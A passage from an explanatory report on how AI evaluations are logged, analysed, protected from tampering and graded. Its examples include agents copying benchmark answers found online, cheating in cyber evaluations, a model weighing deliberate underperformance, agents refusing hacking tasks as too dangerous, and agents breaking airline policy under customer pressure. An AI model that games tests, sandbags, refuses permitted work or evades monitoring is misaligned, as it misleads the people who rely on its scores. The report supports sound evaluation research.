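  "evaluation_id": "repair-100/example-lab/model-m/1790000000",
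  "retrieved_timestamp": "1790000000",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "example-harness", "version": "2.1" },
  "model_info": {
    "id": "example-lab/model-m",
    "inference_platform": "example-lab"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "repair-100",
    "source_data": { "source_type": "other" },
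    "metric_config": { "lower_is_better": false },
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.62,
      "uncertainty": { "standard_error": 0.049 }
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": { "temperature": 1.0 },
      "additional_details": {
        "step_limit": 50,
        "reasoning_effort": "high",
        "runs_per_item": 1
      }
    }
  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": { "format": "jsonl", "rows": 100 }
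}
```

The long number is a date in September 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970. The last line points to the companion file, which has a separate line for the booking task containing the model's tool calls and a score of 1.

Suppose the buyer's record has "third_party", a different inference platform, a step limit of 30 and a score of 0.49. A reader can see that the two runs differed in at least two ways that could affect the score. The records don't show which caused the gap, so the reader would turn to the companion files and count how many of the buyer's failures ended at step 30. If the buyer had left out the step limit and the companion file, the records would show only a different platform, and the reader might well attribute the gap to the platform.

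### What three harnesses save

Few evaluators will type such a record by hand. Batzner and colleagues wrote converters that produce it from the logs of three widely used harnesses: Inspect AI (UK AI Security Institute), HELM (Stanford University) and lm-evaluation-harness (the research group EleutherAI). Their description of the converters shows what each harness's logs contain.

| | Inspect AI | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
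|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | One log file | A folder of several files | One results file, with optional item files |
| Settings | Generation settings, task arguments, software package versions, solver steps | Specifications of the model adapter, metrics and scenario | Global and per-task settings, harness version |
| Item records | Trace of each item, including tool calls | Prompts, reference answers, outputs, scores and token counts | Prompts, responses and scores, only if sample logging is on |
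| Grading | Scores, plus judge model and template where the scorer exposes them | Scores per item and in total | Scores, standard errors and which direction is better |

Inspect's format suits agent evaluations best, because it can record tool calls, limits, the reason a run stopped and full error traces. HELM keeps item records but spreads them over several files, so someone who shares only the summary file leaves out the evidence behind it. Users of lm-evaluation-harness have to make sure sample logging is on before a run if they want item records. Without it, the results file still has the totals and their standard errors, but nobody can find out which questions the model got wrong.

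Conversion can also add information that the harness never recorded. When an item from lm-evaluation-harness has no numeric score, the converter gives it a score of 0 and marks it incorrect, so a reader can't tell a wrong answer from an item that nobody graded. For HELM and Inspect, the converters may fill in a missing score by comparing the output with the reference answer. This is a new grading decision, made after the run by different software, though it may be a reasonable guess. Anyone relying on individual items should keep the original log as well as the converted one.

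### What missing fields cost

Batzner and colleagues give three examples of what can happen when logs aren't compared section by section. In one, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with HELM and 48.8 with lm-evaluation-harness. The two harnesses may read answers differently. For a multiple-choice question, the lm-evaluation-harness converter takes the option to which the model gave the highest probability, while the HELM converter checks whether the model's written answer matches the correct one. A model can give the right option the highest probability but write something else. This may not fully explain the 14.9-point gap, but a table that omits the harness could rank LLaMA 65B above or below a rival depending on which score its compiler found.

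The cause is easier to trace for *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text. Lower is better. An evaluator adds up the model's prediction error over the whole text (the loss, L), divides by the number of units N, and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp( L / N )

Perplexity can be calculated per word or per *token*, the pieces of words that a model processes. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and 782 words, and the total loss is 1,700. The perplexity per token is exp(1.7) ≈ 5.47, and the perplexity per word is exp(1,700/782) ≈ 8.79. Batzner and colleagues report these two values for Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and attribute the whole difference to the choice of denominator.

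Researchers use perplexity, where lower is better, to measure how much compression damages a model. If a compressed Llama-2-7B scored 6.0 per token, someone who compared that with the original's 8.79 per word would wrongly conclude that compression had improved the model. The unit also changes comparisons between models. Llama-2-7B leads OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, by 5.4 points per token but only 3.5 per word, because the two models split text into tokens differently.

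The third example is a repeat of published HELM runs. Batzner and colleagues ran three small open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 benchmarks and compared the results item by item with those HELM had released. Matching the items by hash worked for 39 of the 42 pairs of model and benchmark. The three failures were all on Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same product.

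Both sides had 1,000 Entity-Matching items, numbered identically, but not one item was the same. HELM builds a table of product pairs and draws a sample with a fixed random seed, so everyone should get the same sample. However, the seed fixes only which row positions HELM draws. The two sides used the same recipe, seed and input files with different versions of pandas, a common software library for handling tables. The newer version put the rows in a different order, so the same positions held different product pairs. The team confirmed this by running HELM with both versions and reproducing each side's items. A researcher who had matched items by number would have compared answers to 1,000 pairs of unrelated questions without any warning.

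On another benchmark, a test of logical reasoning in plain English, the items matched but Pythia's scores didn't. HELM's official records showed empty answers with scores of zero, whereas the new runs had non-empty answers and scores that were low but above zero. More detailed HELM files showed that the model had produced text in the official run. Each answer began with a line break, which was also the stop sequence, so the software trimmed everything after it and graded an empty string. The official run had apparently gone through the hosting company Together.ai, while the repeat ran on local software. The summary record showed that the answers were empty, but the team needed the raw output and HELM's own files and source code to find out why.

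The disagreements on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, were more ordinary. Its recipe uses a temperature of 1.0, so the model's answers vary by chance, and the two sides gave an item the same score about 92% of the time. If an item scores 1 with probability p in each run, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.04, this is 92%, even if nothing has gone wrong. Agreement is higher when the items vary in difficulty around the same average, since runs tend to agree on very easy and very hard items.

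HELM's settings for WikiFact called for five answers per question, but its official file stored only one, while the repeat run stored all five. A reader who checked only the settings would have thought the two runs were alike. Some smaller disagreements on other benchmarks remain unexplained. In those cases the answers themselves changed, mostly for Pythia, but the records don't show whether this came from a different copy of the model or from different numerical precision or serving software.

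The log of an agent evaluation should also record the scaffold and the cost. On CORE-Bench Hard, replacing a scaffold called CORE-Agent with Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42.2% to 77.8% but lowered the older Opus 4.1's score from 51.1% to 42.2%. On another benchmark, two scaffolds running GPT-5.4 both scored 45.1%, but one cost $111 in total and the other $166.

Most public results lack the details needed for this kind of investigation. The repository has results in 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues gave each format equal weight and found that, on average, 100% of results named the model and 96% linked to a source. The metric was identified for 77%, the hosting platform for 27%, the temperature for 23%, and the maximum answer length for 23%. If every result counts equally, the platform is missing or marked "unknown" for about 98%. This is partly because large sources then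 count for more, and the paper-discussion site alphaXiv supplied 71% of the runs.

These rates cover only what reached the repository, so some evaluators may have full logs they never published. An audit of about 102,000 published results found similar gaps. People outside the evaluator's organisation cannot use a private log unless the evaluator agrees to share it.

### What NIST and the international network ask for

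Two official documents from 2026 advise evaluators on what to record. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), on 30 January and took comments until 31 March. The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The draft's practices are voluntary and cover choosing a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

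The NIST draft recommends that evaluators document their protocol settings and track results. It also advises them to consider reporting item-level results alongside the totals, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should also report how much each item's outcome varies between runs, and that NIST should treat transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating an agent's safety, not just as an aid to reproducing its score. When the signatories checked transcripts from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, against a list of rules, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final accuracy scores didn't show.

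The international network of government AI bodies followed in July with a more specific list. (It had already published some areas of agreement in February, which grew out of a meeting in San Diego described in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).) International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment. If a judge model does the grading, they should keep its logs as well. They should also record:

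- the model version and the provider that served it
- the exact version of the evaluation code, identified by its commit hash
- the inference settings, prompt templates and scoring configuration
- whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempts to bypass them
- the purpose of each run, such as debugging, development or final test, and how the runs relate to one another

The purpose of a run is easy to overlook, but a log should record it because even a perfect log of one run can't show that there were 19 others. Suppose a developer ran the benchmark 20 times on the version of Model M that has a true accuracy of 62% and solves 24 of the items half the time. If the developer published the best result, it would average about 66.5%, even though every line of its log would be accurate. The network therefore asks evaluators to document which settings they tried and discarded, and to tune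 settings on different items from the ones they use for the final score. The Every Eval Ever schema keeps a separate record for each run, but readers can't count runs that nobody submitted.

The network's guidance is mainly for tests in which a model answers questions. It doesn't cover evaluations of agents, although many of the practices also apply to them. The network also acknowledges that some third-party evaluators lack the resources to do everything, but it doesn't say which items they should prioritize.

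### Full records or partial ones

Batzner and colleagues accept partial records. If someone submits an MMLU score for LLaMA 65B without naming the harness, the validation software accepts the record with a warning, and analysts who need to know the harness can filter it out. A stricter rule would have excluded most of the existing literature. By May 2026 the repository had more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating them all would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model or $368,000 with an expensive one. Those figures assume short questions and leave out agent evaluations, repeated runs and failed attempts, so the real cost would be much higher. Some results can't be repeated at all because the provider no longer offers the model.

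A good argument against this leniency is that evaluators have little reason to record details such as the temperature or host if a result without them gets the same place in a database as a fully documented one. Developers may also report a modest step limit but leave out a generous one. If the field were compulsory, leaving it out would at least be a visible breach of the rules.

But a compulsory field doesn't guarantee useful information. The hosting platform is listed as "unknown" for about 18% of the runs in the repository, which would pass a check that only tests whether the field is filled. Rejecting "unknown" might encourage people to guess, which would be worse than a gap because readers would take the guess for a fact.

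It makes sense to expect a full log from anyone who runs a new evaluation and publishes a claim based on it, but to accept partial records of older results as long as the gaps are marked. Someone running an evaluation today has all the details at hand, and a harness can save most of them automatically, while someone copying a score from a 2023 paper usually can't recover them. A partial record can still support the statement that a developer reported 62%, but not a ranking in which Model M beats a rival by three points, because a different harness or host could easily account for a gap that small.

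Keeping a full log is also a separate obligation from publishing it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and science (ISED), recommends maximum transparency by default but sets a short minimum: the purpose of the measurement, the method, the model and its settings, and the limits on how to interpret the results. An evaluator could publish that minimum and keep the rest of the log for anyone who later has grounds to check it.

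Evaluators with little money can sensibly start by saving what nobody can reconstruct later, namely the exact prompts, the raw outputs before any trimming, the grader's decisions, and the versions of the model, host and software. If HELM had kept only Pythia's trimmed answers, nobody could have discovered that the model had written anything. The standard error can wait, because anyone with the item scores can calculate it.

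## Reading, protecting and sharing logs

An evaluator can keep a complete log and still publish a misleading score if nobody opens the file. Kirgis and colleagues argue that results for AI agents aren't credible unless someone analyses the logs. Their argument has four premises:

1. Companies and governments rely on benchmark scores when they decide whether to deploy agents.
2. Such a decision depends on three inferences: that the score reflects what the agent can do, that this ability carries over to real work, and that the agent will do the work safely.
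3. Each inference can fail without any sign of it in the score.
4. The log contains the evidence that would reveal the failure.

They conclude that log analysis is necessary for a credible evaluation, though not sufficient.

Most of their evidence supports the third premise. They read hundreds of agent logs and compared the problems they found with those reported by several safety organisations. In some tests of online research, agents found the benchmark's own dataset on a public site, noted in their reasoning that it was "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers. Scores can also be too low. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. Scores can also hide unsafe behaviour, because an agent that fails because of a syntax error gets the same 0 as one that fails by deleting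 an entire branch of a customer's code.

These cases show that the inferences can fail, but they don't show how often, because the researchers were looking for failures. The fourth premise is also weaker for the inference to real work, because a trial on the customer's own software would test that inference more directly. The argument is strongest for questions about how the agent got its score or what it did along the way.

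### Three objections

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks, with sounder tasks, tools and graders, won't remove the need to check how an agent reached its answer, because designers can't foresee every shortcut and more capable agents will find more of them. This is convincing for agents with a command line and many steps in which to use it. In July 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The argument is weaker for a short multiple-choice test without tools, which offers little room for shortcuts. Designers also need logs to learn what to repair in a benchmark.

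Others argue that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded, and that separate tests can check for costly or dangerous actions. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where the shortcut may not exist. If Model M passed the booking task by copying the repair from the program's version history, it would have nothing to copy when a customer reported a new fault.

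The suggestion of separate tests is still partly right, because a test designed to provoke a rare dangerous action will produce more examples of it than an ordinary coding benchmark. But such a test would also need logs, since an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gives the same output as one that never considered it.

The third objection is that log analysis has the same flaws as the evaluations it examines. The log of a long run can reach a million tokens, so evaluators use judge models to read it, and judge models make mistakes too. If another judge has to check the first, it isn't clear where the checking stops. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding a specified behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that reading existing logs costs less than running more evaluations.

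The claim about cost is plausible. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps while its context grows steadily to a million tokens. The model rereads its context at every step, so it processes about 50 million tokens in all, whereas a judge processes one million per reading. (Providers often charge less for repeated text, which narrows the gap.)

Their own results are less reassuring about accuracy. When they used judge models to look for faulty tasks in τ-bench, GPT-5 found 92% of the tasks that people considered faulty (its *recall*), but people agreed with only 66% of the tasks it flagged (its *precision*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 96% and a precision of 73%. People labelled the tasks after the judges did, so the judges' verdicts may have influenced them. Judges this accurate can pick out transcripts for people to read, but their raw counts aren't reliable. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, and people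 confirmed 23 of them. The regress ends when people check a sample, although people aren't a perfect standard either. A separate team at Amazon agreed with the first team's verdicts on 41 of the 50 tasks.

### Four principles, applied to Model M

Kirgis and colleagues set out four principles that an evaluator can follow as a procedure. Suppose the buyer of Model M suspects that some of the developer's 62 passes came from repairs copied from the version history.

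The buyer first chooses which inference to test, in this case whether the score reflects ability. That choice determines which errors matter most. Someone looking for agents that delete databases can check every flagged case by hand, so the search should be broad, to miss as few deletions as possible. A buyer estimating how much copying raised a score has to consider both missed cases and false alarms.

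Next, the buyer checks that the log contains everything needed to answer the question, including the outcome of every item and the full instructions. The instructions matter because they may have allowed the agent to consult the history. Kirgis and colleagues report that such gaps in logs often prevent an analysis.

The third step is to label the runs and check those labels against human ones. The buyer writes a rubric for a judge model, which might start as "Did the agent get outside help?" After reading some transcripts, the buyer narrows this to "The agent opened a version of the file from after the repair, and its own repair matches that version." The judge applies the rubric to all the runs, and people label a sample that the buyer didn't use to write the rubric. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) adds that the sample should include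 runs the judge didn't flag, because otherwise nobody would discover what the judge missed. Ideally, the people labeling shouldn't see the judge's verdicts or know what result the researcher expects.

Finally, the buyer relates the labels to the outcomes. Suppose the agent copied in 12 runs. If all 12 failed, copying did nothing to raise the 62%. If 10 of them passed, copying accounts for at most 10 points of the score. The buyer can also calculate a risk ratio, which compares the pass rate in runs with copying to the pass rate in the other 88:

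risk ratio = (10/12) / (52/88) ≈ 1.41

Runs with copying passed about 1.4 times as often as runs without it. This doesn't prove that copying caused the passes, because the agent may have consulted the history mainly on items it would have solved anyway. The buyer could test this by removing the history and running the items again. With more data, a regression can adjust for differences between tasks and models, but Kirgis and colleagues still advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

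### Tools for reading thousands of transcripts

Dubois and colleagues show how people and software can divide the work of reading logs. They ran agents ten times on each of the 40 hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. They then built a judge that sorted transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, in which the agent never attempts the task. In early trials the judge sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified its prompt.

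They did this with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with the software group Meridian Labs. Its basic unit is the *scanner*, a function that takes part of a transcript and returns a result, such as "refusal: yes". A scanner may search for fixed phrases or use a judge model. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to call unavailable tools. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool also reads logs from several systems other than Inspect and can compare a scanner's results with human-labelled examples.

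Docent, from Transluce, helps a user turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a rubric that a judge can apply. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a workflow in which a model reads each transcript separately, for example to find attempts to open files that don't exist, and a later step groups the findings by cause. The user can trace a claim in the final report back to the runs behind it. However, Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that each step can cite only the material it received directly. If a step worked from summaries, the user has to follow the plan back to reach the transcripts.

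Government evaluators use similar methods because they have so many transcripts. CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, found that people could not feasibly review every transcript for cheating, so it built a system of AI reviewers on top of Inspect. AISI has since released Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation of it against the transcript.

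### Protecting a log from alteration

All of this assumes that the log accurately records the run. The developer of Model M could delete the logs of runs in which the model copied a repair, and the buyer could change a logged step limit to win an argument.

The easiest protection is a content hash of the log file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash. If the developer sends the buyer the hash on the day of the run and the log a year later, the buyer can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the file since. The check would prove much less if the hash and log arrived together, because the developer could have edited the log before hashing it. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) applies hashing to tests of computer hardware. Its record stores each number with the hash of the observation it came from, and a reader can check the whole record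 offline from one archive.

A digital signature identifies who signed a file. The developer signs the log with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. This makes it hard for the developer to deny having signed the log, but doesn't prevent the developer from altering the log before signing it.

An append-only log lets people detect later changes and deletions. It often uses a *Merkle tree*, in which software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Anyone who kept an earlier root can ask for a proof that the current log still contains all the old entries unchanged. The proofs are short. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to show that the log contains a given entry.

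These guarantees cover only what someone entered in the log. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that the surrounding system must ensure that all relevant events reach the log that users inspect. Otherwise, a developer could run the benchmark many times and enter only the best run. A benchmark operator could reduce this problem by releasing the test items only after the developer registers the run, but a developer that kept the items could still repeat the test in private.

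### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Stronger methods control the run itself. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its operator. The hardware computes hashes of the software loaded into the enclave and signs them with a built-in key. In *remote attestation*, an outsider verifies the signature using the manufacturer's certificates and checks that the hashes match those of the expected software.

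*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves when a developer won't reveal its model and an auditor won't reveal its test items. Each side checks the enclave's attestation, then sends its files encrypted so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the items to one overall score. A user can later obtain proof that an answer came from the model that received that score.

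The team tested the design with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no GPU, the type of chip that normally runs such models, so they had to compress the model to fit.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
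| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. (Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure of 21.7 times is for ordinary processors relative to the GPU.) At these rates, an evaluation that generates 10 million tokens would cost about $580 and take 63 days on one enclave, compared with $12 and 14 hours on the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, and the team expects a version with secure GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price.

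*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that current secure GPUs don't support work split across several GPUs, although Nvidia has suggested adding this in its next generation. A model too large for one GPU therefore can't yet run in full on secure GPUs. A developer could submit a compressed version and prove that it came from the full model, but this wouldn't prove that the two perform equally well.

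Users must also trust the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker puts a small device between a computer's memory and its slot. Current enclaves encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext each time, and both attacks exploit this to extract secrets. A robust fix would require new hardware, which *TEE Anchor* considers unrealistic as of 2026. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can also use TEE.fail to steal the keys that sign attestations, and to run AI workloads without the GPU protections they are supposed to have.

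The attacks require physical access to the machine. Most strangers lack that access, but a developer that runs the evaluation in its own data centre has it, and the attestation is meant to constrain the developer. Using a machine that someone else controls would be safer.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it doesn't depend on secure hardware. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), many such systems express the statement as a large set of arithmetic operations, and the model's parameters can stay hidden. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, were the first to demonstrate proofs that models with fixed, private parameters had achieved stated scores on public inputs. Schnabl and colleagues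 describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. It also suits question-and-answer tests better than tests of agents, because a proof of the model's arithmetic doesn't establish that a website or command returned what the log contains.

### A perfect record of the wrong run

Suppose the developer and the buyer agree to run Model M on the hundred items in an enclave that nobody can break. The answer limit should be 16,000 tokens, but someone types 1,600 into the settings. The model runs out of tokens on 30 items that it would otherwise have solved, so it scores 32% instead of 62%.

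*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists five checks that an outsider can make on an attested result, and the equivalent checks would all succeed here. They would show that the signature is genuine, the enclave loaded the approved model and instructions, nobody changed the output, the evaluated files match the originals, and a trusted timestamp places the record before the dispute. If the approved settings include the 1,600-token limit, though, the attestation only confirms that the enclave used that limit, even though it is wrong.

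Authentication would rule out tampering as an explanation for the 32%. It wouldn't show that the settings were suitable, the grader was right or the items were representative. Anyone with the full log could find the mistake quickly, because 30 failed runs would all have stopped at 1,600 tokens. But in Schnabl and colleagues' design, only the overall score leaves the enclave. Their MMLU result of 51.4% rises to 57.4% when unreadable answers are excluded, and an outsider with only the attested score couldn't see that difference. An enclave could also publish a hash of the full log, so that an authorised reader could later confirm which file belonged to the score.

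Signatures would have preserved the faults in CORE-Bench's grader and HELM's records, because those faults were not forgeries. Most evaluators should therefore spend their money first on complete logs and on people to read them. Sending a hash to an outsider is also worth doing, since it costs almost nothing. Enclaves make more sense when much depends on the result and neither side trusts the other with its files.

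### Who gets to read the log

There are good reasons not to publish every log. A log of a private benchmark contains its questions and often its answers, which future models could learn in training or find online. Agents tested on Cybench have already found solutions on public websites. Logs can also reveal a developer's prompts and scaffold, or contain working instructions for a cyberattack or a weapon.

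A log can expose private information even if the evaluator puts no personal data in the test. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent called OpenClaw, running in an isolated environment, had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A transcript of that run would contain all of this unless someone removed it.

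Kirgis and colleagues propose redacting logs and using *gated access*, which lets independent evaluators read logs that the public can't. They want developers to release logs on these terms by default whenever they publish a model. The leaderboards for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench have begun to publish logs with their scores.

Redaction works well for names and passwords, which rarely affect whether an answer is right, but a reader who can't see a test question can't check how the answer was graded. Gated access suits test items and dangerous material better, though the public then has to trust the people who are given access. A developer that chooses those people and controls what they may publish can still keep the most important evidence from everyone else.

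Hashing can make both arrangements easier to check. If the developer puts each step of a run into a Merkle tree, it can publish some steps, withhold others and prove that the published ones belong to the original log. An authorised reader could then confirm that the withheld steps are also original and judge whether there were good reasons to hide them. The developer should add random text to short entries before hashing them, because outsiders could otherwise guess their contents.

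### When the model's reasoning is missing

Some developers withhold a model's reasoning or give outsiders only a summary. Outsiders can still see the commands, the tool results and the final answer, so they could catch Model M opening the version history. They would find it much harder to learn what the model was trying to do.

Kirgis and colleagues give two examples of what outsiders could miss without seeing a model's reasoning. In one, OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on a test of its abilities and then answered honestly. In the other, it looked for a leaked solution in a task's metadata and didn't find one. To outsiders, the first case would look like an ordinary correct answer, and the second might look like routine file inspection. They would also struggle to distinguish a model that couldn't solve a problem from one that chose not to.

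A summary restores some of this, but it reflects another model's or person's view of what mattered. "The model considered several approaches" could accurately summarize a passage in which one approach was to deceive the evaluator. Readers also can't check a judge's finding against the original words from a summary, and that check is one of the safeguards Dubois and colleagues recommend against judges that report things that aren't there.

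Even a model's full reasoning is limited evidence, because it may not reflect everything that influenced the answer. A stated plan to cheat is good reason to investigate, but the absence of one doesn't show that the model behaved honestly. Developers that won't publish the reasoning could store it unaltered, give outsiders its hash, and let an independent reader compare a random sample with the summaries. The reader could report how often the summaries left out something important.

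## Scoring by answer keys, tests and other fixed rules

A score in a complete, authentic log can still be wrong because the grading rule is wrong. Rerunning a fixed rule on the same output gives the same verdict, so it never exposes this fault. Someone has to read the runs marked as failures to find false fails, and those marked as successes to find false passes.

### How fixed rules work and fail

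Exact matching compares the model's answer with an answer key, character by character. If the key is "1/2", a model that answers "0.5" gets a false fail. Fuzzy matching may accept any answer that contains the key or differs from it by only a character or two. This reduces false fails but adds false passes, because "not Paris" contains "Paris" and "1915" is one character away from "1914".

Some benchmarks avoid formatting problems by comparing values instead of text. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes one such benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The model submits a short Python function that returns an answer of a stated type, such as an integer. The function has 30 seconds to run, so a correct function that takes 40 seconds scores 0. A model that reaches its limit of one million tokens without submitting anything also scores 0.

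Numerical answers need a tolerance, the largest difference from the key that still counts as correct. The CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" had too small a tolerance, since the answer was within about 0.005% of the expected value. Kirgis and colleagues report that overly strict ranges led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on that benchmark. This roughly matches the gap between the 77.8% it scored with the Claude Code scaffold and the 95% it scored after the repairs. If grading explains that gap, the change of scaffold accounts for the other 36 or so points of the 53-point rise. On HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Too large a tolerance lets wrong answers pass. For example, if the correct answer is an error rate of 0.02 and the grader allows 0.05 either way, an answer of 0 passes.

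Unit tests, like the 14 in the booking task, can also pass bad solutions and fail good ones. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which project maintainers would have refused to merge nearly half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests. Many of the objections concerned readability or the project's own standards. Solutions rejected on those grounds are false passes if the benchmark is presented as a measure of work that a maintainer would accept, but not if it is presented only as a measure of whether the model fixed the fault. Models sometimes also pass by cheating, which raises separate questions about how to count the run.

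An agent that changes bookings or accounts may not return an answer, so the grader compares the final state of the database with a target. τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark, works this way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises it for "unambiguous success criteria", but the person who wrote the target may have made a mistake or overlooked another acceptable outcome. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, instead runs tests on the final state. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), these check that the agent completed the task and made no unintended changes. Such tests can accept several good outcomes, but both methods miss anything that leaves no trace in the data, such as a false statement to a customer.

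A program can grade proofs without an answer key. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. Someone has to translate each conjecture into Lean's language, though, and a bad translation could let a system pass by proving something much easier.

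### The audit of τ-bench Airline

The airline version of τ-bench has 50 tasks. An AI model plays a customer, and the agent under test talks to the customer, looks up and changes bookings, and follows a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues audited the tasks using runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

They first looked for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all agents, and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. The second pattern is suspicious because better agents should do better. But if the answer key breaks the airline's policy, an agent that follows the policy carefully will fail more often than a careless one.

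The team used these patterns to write a rubric for two judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each failed run, the judge checked whether the agent had obeyed the policy and done what the customer asked. If it had, the judge looked for a fault in the key, the database or the instructions that would explain the failure. The researchers then checked every task by hand and found errors in 25 of the 50.

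| Fault | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key expects a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer mentions a "wasted" certificate that nobody defines; the simulated customer confuses the direction of a flight |
| The database, a tool or the grader is faulty | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price; the key and the database give different dates of birth |

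The separate team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on this list. Even if only those 20 were faulty, they would make up 40% of the benchmark.

Kirgis and colleagues measured the effect on pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent tries. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced the measure for work such as customer service, where a company needs the agent to succeed every time. If an agent succeeded in c of its n runs of an item, the estimate for that item is:

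pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formula gives the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and averaging it over the items gives the benchmark's pass^k. For an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so pass^5 is 56/252 ≈ 22%. Raising 80% to the fifth power gives 33%, but that method overestimates on average because a lucky set of runs raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

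The 13 agents had a mean pass^5 of 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 that remained after the team removed the faulty ones. Their mean on the faulty tasks must therefore have been 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%, which means they almost never succeeded reliably on those tasks.

The evidence that those 25 tasks were faulty is the explanation of what is wrong with each one, which other people can check. The doubling of the score isn't evidence, because removing 25 sound tasks that agents nearly always failed would have raised it just as much. The rubric excluded runs that the benchmark had marked as successes, so the judges weren't looking for false passes, and the 40.0% may include some.

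Even on sound tasks, the score doesn't show how agents fail. In 13 of the remaining 25 tasks, the customer pushes the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

### Audits of coding and mathematics benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to screen out faulty items before anyone relied on them. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench items, and OpenAI kept 500, which *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a more reliable test. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many faults had survived the review.

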